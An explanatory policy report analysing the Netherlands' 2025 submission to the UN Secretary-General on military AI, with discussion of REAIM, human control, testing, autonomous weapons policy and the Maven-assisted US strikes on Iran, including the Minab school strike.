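# The Netherlands' 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General on artificial intelligence in the military domain

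## Why the Netherlands wrote to the Secretary-General

On 7 April 2025 the Netherlands sent the UN Secretary-General a four-page statement of its views on artificial intelligence (AI) in the military domain. The UN General Assembly had invited all governments to send one. The Kingdom of the Netherlands' *National contribution to SG report* (2025) begins with what the country has already done about military AI. It then has four headed sections, which cover opportunities for international peace and security, challenges to it, the responsible application of AI, and, briefly, autonomous weapon systems.

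The Netherlands' basic position, stated in one sentence, is that military AI must comply with international law. For the Dutch government, this includes the UN Charter (with its rules on when a state may use force), international humanitarian law (the rules on how armed forces may fight, including the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants) and international human rights law. The General Assembly had already adopted this position in December 2024, in a resolution the Netherlands put forward, so the Dutch government did not have to argue for it in 2025.

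### Resolution 79/239

The Netherlands tabled resolution 79/239 together with the Republic of Korea. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador for disarmament, explained the reasons for it in October 2024 to the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security. In that speech, the Kingdom of the Netherlands' *UNGA 1C*, he said that AI had already been used in armed conflict over the past year, "in some cases with devastating humanitarian effects". Two international summits had discussed the subject outside the UN, and he thought it was time to discuss it within the UN. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, counts 79/239 as the Assembly's first resolution on military AI. According to its *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, states had previously discussed the subject only in smaller groups.

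The First Committee approved the draft on 6 November 2024 by 165 to 2 with 6 abstentions, and the Dutch representative told the meeting that more than 60 delegations had co-sponsored it, as the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* reports. The full Assembly adopted it on 24 December by 159 to 2 with 5 abstentions. Russia and North Korea cast the only votes against both times. The UN General Assembly voting record for December lists Belarus, Ethiopia, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia as abstaining and another 27 states as not voting. Votes in favour fell between the two votes because more states were missing.

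The Government of the Netherlands' web page *United Nations adopts Dutch AI resolution* gives 6 November as the date of adoption, but that was only the committee stage. It also presents the resolution as the foundation for international norms "that countries must follow", which is a hope about later agreements. The resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2024), contains affirmations, encouragements and requests, and Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations to governments.

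The Assembly's most important affirmation, in paragraph 1, is that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI. The preamble lists eleven stages of that cycle, from "pre-design" through testing, sale and use to decommissioning. This breadth matters because many choices that determine how a system behaves in battle are made years earlier, when an engineer picks the training data or a ministry signs the purchase contract. But the paragraph's qualifier is circular, since it says the law applies "to matters governed by it". The Assembly left open which rules bind the engineer, and how. The Secretary-General later called the affirmation an important baseline and said that important questions about how the law applies still needed answers.

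The Netherlands wrote its submission in response to paragraph 7, in which the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views on the opportunities and challenges of military AI, "with specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems". A Group of Governmental Experts had already been working on those weapons since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1981 treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The group's chair, In den Bosch, was also the diplomat who asked the Assembly to open a second discussion alongside it.

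### Two kinds of system, and some other terms

What paragraph 7 excludes and includes depends on the distinction between autonomous weapon systems and decision support systems, which runs through the whole debate. In *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, Palayer and Bruun (2025), writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), say an autonomous weapon system is commonly characterised as one that can select and engage targets without human intervention once someone has activated it. For example, a crew might send out a drone over a stretch of coast, and the drone might pick out a ship and strike it without anyone approving that particular attack. A decision support system is software that analyses data and suggests options or targets to a person, who then decides. For example, a program might sort through hours of drone footage and mark one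 building as a probable ammunition store, and an officer would look at the result and decide whether to order a strike.

The image-recognition software in the two cases could be identical. The difference is who takes the last step, and in practice it can become small. If the officer has forty such suggestions to get through in an hour, he may start approving them without really looking. This is called automation bias, which *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) explains as over-trusting a machine and reflexively agreeing with its recommendations. So a discussion "other than" autonomous weapons still covers software that helps to choose whom to attack. It also covers a great deal of office work, such as payroll, recruitment and promotions, which Steene and Jenks include among military uses of AI. UNODA notes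 that no definition of AI has universal agreement.

Two other terms recur in the Dutch text. "Context-appropriate human judgment and control" is the Dutch standard for the human role, meaning that the amount of control required depends on the system and the situation. Software that proposes targets in a crowded city might require much stricter control than a ship's defences against incoming missiles, where the crew has seconds to react over open sea. Testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) is the set of checks that a system works as intended for a given use. For example, TEVV should reveal that a vehicle-recognition program trained on pictures of desert fails in snow.

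### From the letter to the report

UNODA began collecting views on 12 February 2025 by sending a note verbale, a formal diplomatic letter, to all member and observer states. It sent similar letters to international organisations, the Red Cross, researchers, campaign groups and companies, because paragraph 8 of the resolution invited their views. To help governments prepare, UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, issued the briefing note *AI in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli and Afina, 2025), which included background, points to consider and a reading list. States had until 11 April to submit views for the printed annex, and the Dutch text arrived on 7 April.

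The UN Secretary-General's report, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2025), is dated 5 June and numbered A/80/78. The introduction, the summary of states' views and the Secretary-General's conclusions take up 14 of its 151 pages. Most of the rest reprints the replies. The annex includes replies from thirty-one states and the European Union. Russia sent its views although it had voted against the resolution, and so did Iran, which had abstained. The United States voted for the resolution but is not among the thirty-one.

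### The record the Netherlands cites

The submission lists what the Netherlands has hosted, signed or started since 2023 before making any argument. The list is partly meant to show that the Dutch government has standing on the issue, because it was organising talks on military AI before the UN took the matter up. None of the items is a treaty, which suggests that the Dutch have so far favoured other kinds of instrument.

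The first is the summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023. South Korea co-hosted it. About 2,000 people attended from governments, companies, universities and civil society, according to the Government of the Netherlands (2023). The submission says that the Netherlands and 57 other participating governments agreed on a Call to Action. *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (Geneva Centre for Security Policy, 2023) puts the total at 57, including every permanent member of the Security Council except Russia.

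The Call, as published by REAIM (2023), has 25 points. Its mild requests to states are to build knowledge through research and training, exchange good practices, and develop national frameworks, strategies and principles on responsible military AI. The nearest thing to a commitment is a promise to work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions when they use AI. One point is more direct than the rest about why governments find the subject hard. Armies may end up at a military disadvantage if they adopt AI too slowly, and may cause unintended harm if they adopt it without enough testing. The Call has no deadlines and does not make anyone responsible for checking what states do.

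At the same summit, the United States launched its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the Netherlands has endorsed. Few states endorsed it at first. Palayer and Bruun write that the United States revised the text, dropping a passage on AI in nuclear command and control that some governments had read as legitimising nuclear weapons, and that 58 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024.

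The Declaration, which has ten measures, is the most specific text on the Dutch list. Endorsing states should, for instance, carry out legal reviews or take similar steps, put senior officials in charge of overseeing high-consequence systems, and train users well enough to reduce automation bias. They should test each system for well-defined uses across its whole life and be able to switch off any that behaves in unintended ways. They also undertake to release "appropriate information" about how they carry out the measures. Steene and Jenks write in their commentary that the Declaration neither adds to nor alters any state's legal obligations. They had no reason to play it down, since Steene helped to develop it and both men advised the US military. They explain that the measure on transparent and auditable development concerns transparency to a state's own defence personnel, so it gives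 outsiders no right to inspect the systems.

South Korea hosted the second REAIM summit in Seoul in September 2024, with the Netherlands among the co-hosts. The summit produced the Blueprint for Action, which Lee's Reuters report, *South Korea summit announces 'blueprint' for using AI in the military*, described as more practical than the 2023 document but still not legally binding. The South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) likewise calls it a "declarative document" with the support of 61 states. Palayer and Bruun, writing later, count 63. Lee reports that 96 countries sent government representatives, so roughly a third of them did not support the document.

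In the Blueprint's twenty points (REAIM, 2024), the supporting states stress the need for national strategies, standards and laws on military AI and encourage effective legal reviews. They agree that appropriate human involvement must continue, including human judgment and control over the use of force, and that humans must control every action critical to a decision on nuclear weapons. They commit to further discussion of testing protocols and accountability. They also say that work on responsible AI should not hamper research and innovation, and that governance should be "flexible, balanced, and realistic", three adjectives the Dutch government repeated in its submission.

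China, India and Israel attended in Seoul but did not join the Blueprint, and the organisers had not invited Russia because of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. This gives some substance to Russia's objection two months later that resolution 79/239 reflected the views of a non-inclusive group of states. Russia also complained of unclear terms and a risk to existing forums such as the Group of Governmental Experts. The December vote is evidence against the charge of non-inclusiveness, since China, India and Israel all voted yes and the total of 159 was more than twice the support for the Blueprint. The resolution probably drew more support partly because it demands less. Palayer and Bruun see it as carrying the spirit of the Blueprint into the UN, but without the reference to weapons of mass destruction, and it mainly initiates a round of letters and a report. Still, a Dutch government that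 wanted every military power in the discussion had good reason to prefer the UN to another summit declaration.

REAIM also holds regional meetings between summits, which Singapore, Kenya, Türkiye, Chile and the Netherlands had hosted by the time of the submission. At the 2023 summit, the Dutch government launched an expert body, the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (GC REAIM). The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, a Dutch think tank, explains that it runs the Commission's secretariat at the request of the Dutch foreign ministry. The Commission has no authority of its own over states. Its task was to work out what "responsible" means for military AI and to draft short- and long-term recommendations for governments and others. It also sent the Secretary-General its own paper, which appears in the same report as the Dutch submission.

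Much of this was unfinished in April 2025. The Commission published its main report on 24 September (UNODA, *Responsible by Design*, 2025). Spain hosted the third REAIM summit in February 2026, and SIPRI researchers took part. The Assembly also agreed to hold informal exchanges on military AI during 2026 (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2026).

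### Legal weight, and two versions of the text

The submission records a national view and binds no state, including the Netherlands, whose obligations come from the treaties it has joined and from customary law. The Secretary-General summarised the replies "without prejudice to their individual positions", so a Dutch idea does not become UN policy by appearing in his summary. Such a paper can put on record how a government interprets existing law, and other governments and lawyers may later quote it back to that government. The exact wording therefore deserves some attention, especially as two versions are in circulation.

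The Secretary-General's report reprints the Dutch text on pages 53 to 57 with some small cuts, most of them harmless. For example, one cut removes a description of REAIM as an "incubator" for ideas and common understanding.

In the original, the Dutch government observes that nobody can expect AI applications to reason or function as humans do, and concludes that deploying them in specific contexts could therefore violate international law. A second cut in the UN reprint removes that conclusion but keeps the observation. The UN version still warns about unlawful results, but only from systems that are defective because they are unpredictable, discriminatory or badly adapted to their setting. The missing sentence seems to go further, since on a natural reading it covers a system that works exactly as its designers intended but is used where the law calls for human reasoning.

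The third difference is that the reprint omits the words "for combatants" from the original's statement that AI-driven targeting could increase the intensity and lethality of conflicts "for combatants". Without them, the sentence covers civilians as well, which fits poorly with the hope, expressed a page earlier, that AI will help to protect them. Editing for length is the most probable explanation for all three differences. The Secretary-General's summary refers to lethality "for combatants", which suggests that its drafter used the uncut text. The version of 7 April is the one to cite for the Dutch view on when military AI is unlawful.

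## The benefits and dangers the Netherlands sees

For the Dutch government, the main military benefits of AI are speed and scale. Software can work through far more data than a team of analysts, and much faster, so commanders get a nearly live picture of events along with suggested courses of action. The government also lists speed and scale among the dangers, as reasons why AI might escalate a conflict and make it more lethal. Whether the benefits outweigh the dangers therefore depends a good deal on how armed forces use the time they save, for example to check each target more carefully or to attack more targets.

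### Four benefits

The first benefit the Netherlands lists is better information for commanders. Its examples mostly concern civilian life: how populations behave in a conflict zone, climate security and gender-based violence, along with the habits of terrorist organisations. The government reasons that commanders who understand these things will manage risks and conflicts better, and that this helps peace. The last step is weak because an accurate map of where people are can help a commander plan a more effective attack as well as keep an attack away from them.

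The Netherlands also wants armed forces to exchange data faster with each other and with aid organisations, monitors and local governments. Networked sensors would feed "single sources of truth" (records that all users consult), and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) would pass the data on. The government expects this to help with early warning and crisis management. For example, two armies and a ceasefire monitor that see the same record of a troop movement are less likely to disagree about it. But an error in a shared record reaches everyone who relies on it.

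The submission discusses the protection of civilians at greatest length. AI can find patterns in large amounts of data, and departures from those patterns. A program that follows the traffic around a building might detect that many children arrive every morning, and an officer who learns this may take the building off a target list. The government expects AI to reduce misidentifications, collateral damage and casualties. It also hopes that AI will spot threats to civilians in time for armed forces to respond, help to plan deliveries of food, shelter and medical care, and gather evidence after an attack about what caused the harm and who was responsible.

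The claim that military AI can make soldiers safer is the easiest to accept. An uncrewed vehicle that watches the seabed or searches for survivors in a storm keeps people out of danger, and fewer injuries mean lower medical costs. But a government that risks fewer of its own soldiers may be readier to use force. Argentina's reply, reprinted in the Secretary-General's report, includes a lower threshold for the use of force among the challenges of military AI, while the Dutch list leaves it out.

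### The dangers

The Dutch government's first concern is cyberattacks and the manipulation of information, both of which generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) makes easier. During an operation, they can disrupt communications and complicate decisions. Over time, they can erode trust in an army's own communications and between states that are already close to conflict. For example, a forged order does harm if someone obeys it, and more harm later if it makes officers doubt genuine orders.

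AI systems may also lead an army to break the law. Developers may have adapted a system poorly to its setting, its data or military jargon, so it oversimplifies the decision. It may behave unpredictably, discriminate on irrelevant characteristics or propose something unlawful. An officer then has to notice the problem, and automation bias makes that less likely. The Dutch submission discusses automation bias mainly as an obstacle to assigning responsibility afterwards. If an officer approves a bad suggestion from a system that is usually right, the officer, the commander who set the pace and the company that supplied the software can each blame the others.

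The government's argument about escalation depends on the OODA loop, a military model of decision-making. A commander observes what is happening, orients (works out what it means), decides and acts, then observes the result. The side that completes the loop faster can act before its opponent has understood the situation. The government worries that AI speeds up the loop while its analysis does not match the other side's intentions.

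Suppose a country moves missile batteries for an exercise, and its neighbour's software rates the move as preparation for an attack. The neighbour's government might telephone the first country if it had a day to think, but if it thinks it has ten minutes, it may put its own forces on alert. The first country's software will detect that too. Neither government wants a war and humans have made every decision, so keeping humans in charge would not be enough to remove the danger.

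AI can also find targets faster than people can, and the government expects this to make conflicts more intense and more lethal for combatants. Armies buy such software to find enemy forces faster, and international humanitarian law generally allows attacks on combatants, but this speed also endangers an army's own soldiers once the opponent has the same software.

The Dutch government adds that AI could favour attack over defence, because new applications appear faster than armed forces can learn to counter them. It offers no evidence for this, and AI could instead favour defence. Some states told the Secretary-General that AI can detect intrusions and help to protect critical infrastructure. If the Dutch are right, escalation becomes more likely, because a state that expects to lose by waiting has a reason to strike first. Several states also warned of an arms race, as did UNIDIR's road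 map for policy on military AI (2025). The Dutch list of dangers does not include an arms race, although its concerns about speed and attack imply that risk.

Terrorist groups and criminal networks may also get military AI, and the government fears that it could make chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons more accessible to them. The problem of scale here is that more people gain access to expert help. The danger probably differs by weapon, since a nuclear bomb requires material that is very hard to get even with such help. When the Secretary-General warns that AI can lower the barrier to acquiring weapons of this kind, he mentions only chemical and biological ones.

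### More targets, less time for each

AI could make each suggested target more reliable and still cause more mistakes, as an invented example shows. Suppose a headquarters nominates 10 targets a day and 10% of them are wrong. Software then raises the number to 100 a day and lowers the error rate to 5%. Wrong nominations rise from one a day to five. The officers who review the targets still have 600 minutes a day, so their average time per target falls from 60 minutes to 6.

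| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Targets nominated per day | 10 | 100 |
| Error rate | 10% | 5% |
| Wrong nominations per day | 1 | 5 |
| Review time per target | 60 minutes | 6 minutes |

The software would need an error rate of 1% to keep wrong nominations at one a day, and the headquarters would need ten times as much reviewing time to keep spending an hour on each target.

The number of wrong targets that get through depends on the review. Suppose, again only for illustration, that officers catch 80% of the wrong ones when they have an hour and 40% when they have six minutes. The change would then raise the number that get through from one every five days to three a day. Automation bias makes such a drop in the catch rate more likely, because an officer who has just seen nineteen good suggestions has little reason to suspect the twentieth.

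The new process still does slightly worse if the army would have attacked the same 100 targets anyway, only over ten days, as a defender of the Dutch position could reply. The software cuts wrong nominations from 10 to 5, but the slow review lets through 2 of the 10 and the fast review lets through 3 of the 5. If officers took the full hour over each of the 100 targets, only 1 wrong nomination would get through, and civilians would be safer than before. So the Dutch claim about misidentification is plausible for a single target, but for a whole campaign it also requires that the number of targets does not grow too much and that the review stays thorough.

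### ICRAC's objections

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of experts in AI, robotics, law and other fields, sent the Secretary-General its own views four days after the Dutch submission. ICRAC (2025) doubts that AI makes targeting more accurate, partly because someone has to label people, buildings and patterns of activity to train the software, and the labels are often vague, such as "affiliates" of an armed group. A program might apply such a label consistently and still pick out people whom the law protects, such as a man who often phones a fighter because they are brothers. The invented example above omits this problem because it assumes that someone knows which nominations are wrong.

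ICRAC also objects that this kind of targeting relies on mass surveillance, citing Human Rights Watch's research on Israeli operations in Gaza. It adds that predictions from old data may fail when a conflict changes quickly. The surveillance objection is a problem for the Dutch plan to protect civilians, which requires armed forces to know a lot about them, because the same data could put some of them under suspicion. The Dutch government does not mention this risk.

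ICRAC overstates its case on speed. It writes that faster target generation makes human judgment impossible or, in practice, meaningless, but this depends on how many people review the targets and how long they have. Its doubts about why armies want the speed are more convincing. Each side says it must speed up because the other is, and ICRAC calls the link between faster targeting and military success "questionable at best". However, the paper is a short argument and has no figures on errors or casualties.

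### Maven in the strikes on Iran

The US air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, is a large documented case of military AI use. US forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir's decision support system. Klare (2026) explains in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the system combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. It helps to identify targets and proposes which unit should attack them, from where and with which weapons. After a strike, it can go through the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. Anthropic's language model Claude became part of the system in late 2024. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic, which refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and has recruited other companies.

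The Dutch were right about speed and scale. *AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026) reports that US forces carried out 5,500 strikes in the first 11 days of the war, an average of 500 a day. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, said that AI did in seconds work that usually took hours or days, and that a human always made the final decision. His statement doesn't show how much checking came before each decision.

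On the first day of the campaign, missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab. Airwars (2026), which records civilian harm, identified 157 dead by name, 123 of them children. The school was next to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and its site had once been part of the base. The New York Times (2026) concluded from its visual investigation that a fence separating the two had gone up between 2013 and 2016.

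Accounts of AI's role changed during the year. In March, officials told the newspaper that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and they blamed people. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises Bloomberg's later interviews with people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. In this account, people also made the decision, but military records still labelled the site as a Revolutionary Guards facility, Maven included it among the recommended targets, and some staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site, which Bloomberg connected with staff cuts.

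Over-trust and outdated records could both have contributed, but they call for different remedies. More time and better training might help officers who trust a system too much, but would not have helped much if the officers had only the old record to look at. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* argues that without comparing new satellite images with older ones, reviewers had little reason to doubt that the area was a military target. A "single source of truth" is weak when nobody checks it against a second source. One apparently existed here, since The Decoder reports that the military missed a note identifying the building as a school.

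But Minab also partly supports the Dutch government's case for AI, since the government hopes AI will do work such as comparing images from different years and flagging a new wall. The Decoder adds that some targeting experts hope automatic checks against public services such as Google Maps would flag anomalies for a person to examine. By September, US Central Command had tightened its targeting procedures and was using more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

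### What the evidence can show about civilian harm

Minab shows how a targeting process that includes AI can fail, but not whether AI raised or lowered the number of civilian deaths in the campaign as a whole. To find that out, researchers would need similar strikes planned without AI. There are hardly any, because Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes, according to a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus. Casualty records also leave out any deaths that AI prevented. If Maven led an officer to cancel an attack on another school, Airwars would have no deaths there to record.

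The overall death toll is also inconclusive. Amnesty International USA cites official figures of at least 2,362 civilians killed between 28 February and 7 April, including 383 children. These figures cover Israeli as well as US strikes, and they do not separate people who died because of a wrong target from people who died near a lawful one. The children killed at Minab make up almost a third of the 383, and a low average error rate would be little reassurance when harm is this concentrated.

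Direct measurements of accuracy, such as how often Maven and human analysts correctly identify the same objects, would be more useful. An army might adopt such a system for its speed even if its analysts were more accurate. The Netherlands does not consider this possibility in its argument about misidentification.

Legally, precautions matter more than averages. Human Rights Watch (2026) points out that an attacker must do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. Having only six minutes seems a poor excuse if the commander caused the shortage of time by choosing to nominate more targets than his staff could check. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the Minab strike was a war crime.

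The aftermath is also relevant to the Dutch hope that AI will improve investigations, because better data analysis will not make anyone accountable if a government keeps the results to itself. Airwars' researchers went through dozens of sources and reconstructed family trees to name the dead, and software could probably speed up such work. But the Pentagon holds the records of who approved the target and what they checked. By 23 October it had not published its findings, and Bloomberg reported that officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections.

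### Nuclear command and control

The only nuclear danger the submission mentions is that terrorists and other non-state groups might acquire nuclear weapons. It does not discuss AI in nuclear command and control, the systems leaders use to receive warning of an attack and order the use of nuclear weapons. Several other states raised this issue in their replies, and the Secretary-General urged nuclear-armed states to agree that humans will make any decision on nuclear use. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that numerous participants took the same view in June 2026 at the first UN meeting on military AI.

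The omission probably does not reflect disagreement, since the Netherlands had endorsed the Seoul Blueprint, which calls for human control over every action critical to a decision on nuclear weapons. But the omission means the Dutch argument about escalation lacks its most serious example. A leader warned of a nuclear attack may have only minutes to respond. If an AI system has misread the data, the leader could start a nuclear war by mistake, even though a human made the final decision.

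## Human control, testing and autonomous weapons

The Dutch government relies on human control to limit many of these dangers but does not ask for as much control as possible. It writes that "context-appropriate human judgment and control must be retained" and that humans must remain responsible and accountable. The next heading in the submission is "More human control does not ensure more responsible AI".

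### Two terms for the human role

Under the Dutch standard, the human role can range from directly controlling a system to supervising one that does most things by itself. The government says the degree of control should depend on the operational context, the system's parameters, how people and the machine interact, and the effect on the system's ability to operate autonomously in hostile environments. The last factor is the most contestable because it seems to make military usefulness, as well as the risk to civilians, a reason for choosing more or less control.

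Campaign groups and many governments prefer the term "meaningful human control", which emphasises the quality of control. A person who presses a button without knowing what the weapon will hit has only nominal control. Supporters of the term usually treat it as a threshold and want to ban weapons that fall below it, whereas the Dutch term describes a sliding scale. The choice of words may matter less than this suggests, since Human Rights Watch, in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), asks for a ban on systems that inherently lack control under either term.

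Governments disagree about both terms. According to paragraph 34 of the Secretary-General's report, many states stressed human control and responsibility at all times, and some replies described one or the other concept as important. Other states considered both insufficiently defined. One view was that "meaningful human control" could hamper legitimate research or unduly restrict military AI. The report's summary mentions no such objection to the Dutch term, which may be part of its diplomatic appeal.

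### Why more control may not help

The Netherlands argues, roughly, that no single rule about the human role suits every military situation, so the required degree of human involvement has to be set case by case. It reasons that situations differ in how much time people have, how much they can see and who might get hurt, and that a form of control that prevents mistakes in one situation may achieve nothing in another, or even do harm.

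A ship under missile attack illustrates this argument. Suppose three missiles appear at once 15 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres per second. They will reach the ship in 50 seconds. If an officer needs 20 seconds to check and approve each interception, the ship can stop two missiles, but the third will hit it. The captain can still exercise control earlier, by deciding when to switch the system on, which part of the sky it covers and how fast an object must fly before it counts as a threat.

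Singapore used a similar air-defence example in the expert group on autonomous weapons when it objected to a proposal that humans remain able to give effect to their judgment throughout a system's operation (automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which wants strict rules on these weapons, agreed that humanitarian law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon, but it holds that humans must control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack.

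A drone with a jammed radio link is a harder case. If an operator must always be able to call off an attack, the drone has to turn back whenever it loses contact, and the enemy can defeat it with a jammer. If the drone continues instead, the loss of human control depends on what it does next. It may fly on to a radar station that an officer has already chosen, in which case the main loss is that nobody can stop it if a bus pulls up outside. Or it may search for its own targets and attack something that no officer chose. Jamming also exposes a weakness in the Dutch list of factors, because if a hostile environment justifies less human control, the enemy helps determine how much control protects civilians.

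An officer who approves a machine-made target list formally has a lot of control. Commanders could require a second and a third signature, but automation bias may affect all three officers if they spend a few minutes looking at the same screen. The Dutch heading is correct here if "more control" means more approvals. If it means more time, independent sources and a real chance to refuse, more control would very probably make the attacks more responsible. The Dutch government does not distinguish between these two meanings, and its argument is much weaker for the second.

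Four academics from Queen Mary University of London, the Asser Institute and the universities of Southern Denmark and Utrecht discuss this officer's problem in a joint reply in the annex to the Secretary-General's report. They argue that governments see decision support systems as mere tools and assume that human reviewers will correct the errors, although the software has already shaped what the reviewers see and which options they consider. Its speed and complexity also make it hard to question. They conclude that human control is often superficial. Besides automation bias, they mention anchoring, the tendency to stick close to the first suggestion.

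The academics' reply is short and gives no figures, so "frequently" is hard to check. But the mechanism is plausible and matches reports that some US staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much before the Minab strike. The academics want safeguards that keep key legal assessments, such as whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, grounded in human judgment. They do not ask for a ban on decision support systems. They also do not oppose the Dutch standard, since they use "meaningful" and "context-appropriate" side by side, and two of them sit on the Global Commission that the Netherlands launched.

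### The case for a minimum

The main objection to the Dutch argument is that the lack of one right level of human control does not rule out a minimum that applies everywhere. Regulators can set a maximum dose for a medicine even though the right dose differs from patient to patient. For the jammed drone, a minimum could be that it may finish an attack on a target a human has chosen but may not pick a new one. Human Rights Watch (2026) supported a requirement of this kind in the expert group, under which only a human can change a system's target and mission parameters.

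Case-by-case judgment also leaves open who judges. In practice, the state that wants to use the system would decide, and outsiders would rarely see its reasoning. Russia's position shows that this might constrain states very little. Its delegate said in September 2026 that human control is important for compliance with humanitarian law, but that states should decide its specific forms and methods, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria warned at the same meeting that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine international law.

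The Dutch government has a fairly good reply. Its position still requires states to retain human judgment and control and to keep humans accountable, and humanitarian law applies in every case, however much of the work a machine does. A detailed universal rule could also be wrong for some systems, as the ship example shows, or could drive away the states that have the most weapons.

Someone can be accountable for an attack without having had the time or information to prevent a mistake. The word "retained" rules out having no control, but the submission contains little about how much control is needed beyond that. The ICRC's position seems better because it sets a minimum and still allows for context. The ICRC told the expert group that certain measures, such as limits on targets, area and duration, should be compulsory for every autonomous weapon, while their details could vary from case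 to case. A commander would always have to limit the area, for example, but the limit could be much wider at sea than in a town. The Dutch could accept this and keep their point about differing situations.

### What testing and training can establish

The Dutch approach focuses largely on what happens before deployment. The government wants states to use "proven and reliable" testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) procedures to find problems and remove or reduce them. Testing produces data about how a system behaves, and evaluation judges whether the results are good enough. Verification checks that the developers built what the specification describes, and validation checks that the system suits its intended use.

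Good TEVV can establish how often a system fails under known conditions and what its limits are. It can also include the operators. For example, an army could measure automation bias by hiding wrong targets in an exercise and counting how many its officers catch. The Dutch government wants personnel to train with a system before deployment so that they understand its capabilities and limitations. An officer who knows that a program confuses buses with missile launchers in low light can be more suspicious of its suggestions at dusk.

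If a program makes no mistakes in 300 independent trials, testers can be 95% confident only that its true error rate is below about 1%. At a 1% error rate, an army that carries out 500 strikes a day, as US forces did early in the Iran war, could make five errors a day. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the battlefield, but in a war the enemy builds decoys and changes its vehicles, civilians flee along new roads, and developers update the software. Training has the same weakness, because officers learn only about failures that someone has already found.

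The remedy is to keep testing and monitoring a system while it is in use. Several states told the Secretary-General that testing should continue throughout the life cycle, and his summary also mentions monitoring of performance. The Dutch submission discusses only checks and training before deployment. The omission is probably due to brevity, since the US-led Political Declaration that the Netherlands endorsed calls for testing across a system's whole life.

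The submission also does not mention legal reviews of new weapons, although several other states stressed them. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties, including the Netherlands, to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. TEVV cannot replace such a review. A weapon could find and attack armed men with perfect reliability, and pass every technical test, but still be unlawful because it could not recognise those who were surrendering. The Netherlands has supported legal reviews elsewhere, including in the Seoul Blueprint, so the omission does not suggest that it opposes them.

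### Dutch policy on autonomous weapons

The submission ends with two sentences on autonomous weapons. The government sees clear parallels between talks on these weapons and talks on military AI in general, and calls them "complementary and mutually beneficial". This makes sense in substance, because automation bias, testing and accountability matter in both. The academics likewise want lessons from the long debate on autonomous weapons to inform work on decision support systems, which have no comparable forum.

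The Netherlands also had a diplomatic reason to call the talks complementary. Some states thought the Group of Governmental Experts was the best place to discuss all military AI, while others objected that its mandate was too narrow and that not every country belongs to the underlying convention. This description let the Netherlands support a new UN discussion without weakening the group, which its ambassador chaired.

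The Dutch government does not say in its submission whether it wants to ban autonomous weapons. The UN had collected governments' views on that question in 2024 for a separate report, A/79/88. In a 2022 joint working paper, the Netherlands, Finland, France, Germany, Norway, Spain and Sweden proposed outlawing lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulating other lethal weapons with autonomous functions. The Netherlands therefore accepts a minimum, but a low one, because few armies would admit to wanting a weapon outside their own chain of command. Most of the practical effect would have to come from the regulations.

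### The text of September 2026

Robert in den Bosch chaired the expert group from 2024 to 2026. Over 30 days of formal meetings and many informal ones, governments negotiated over a "rolling text", a draft that he revised as they went. As late as March 2026, the draft proposed "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to a Reuters story on ThePrint. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, called it "an important step in the regulation of lethal autonomous weapon systems", quoted in The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

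The report contains non-binding "elements of an instrument", including prohibitions, measures to reduce risk and provisions on accountability. Governments also agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems. It covers weapons and technological components that, operating together, can identify, select and engage a target with loss of life, without intervention by a human operating the system. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari argues that without those words, the definition could include sensors and analytical software merely because they might feed data to an autonomous weapon, and that states might then have to review them under Article 36. If he is right, some decision support software could count as part of an autonomous weapon system, which would strengthen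 the Dutch case for linking the two discussions.

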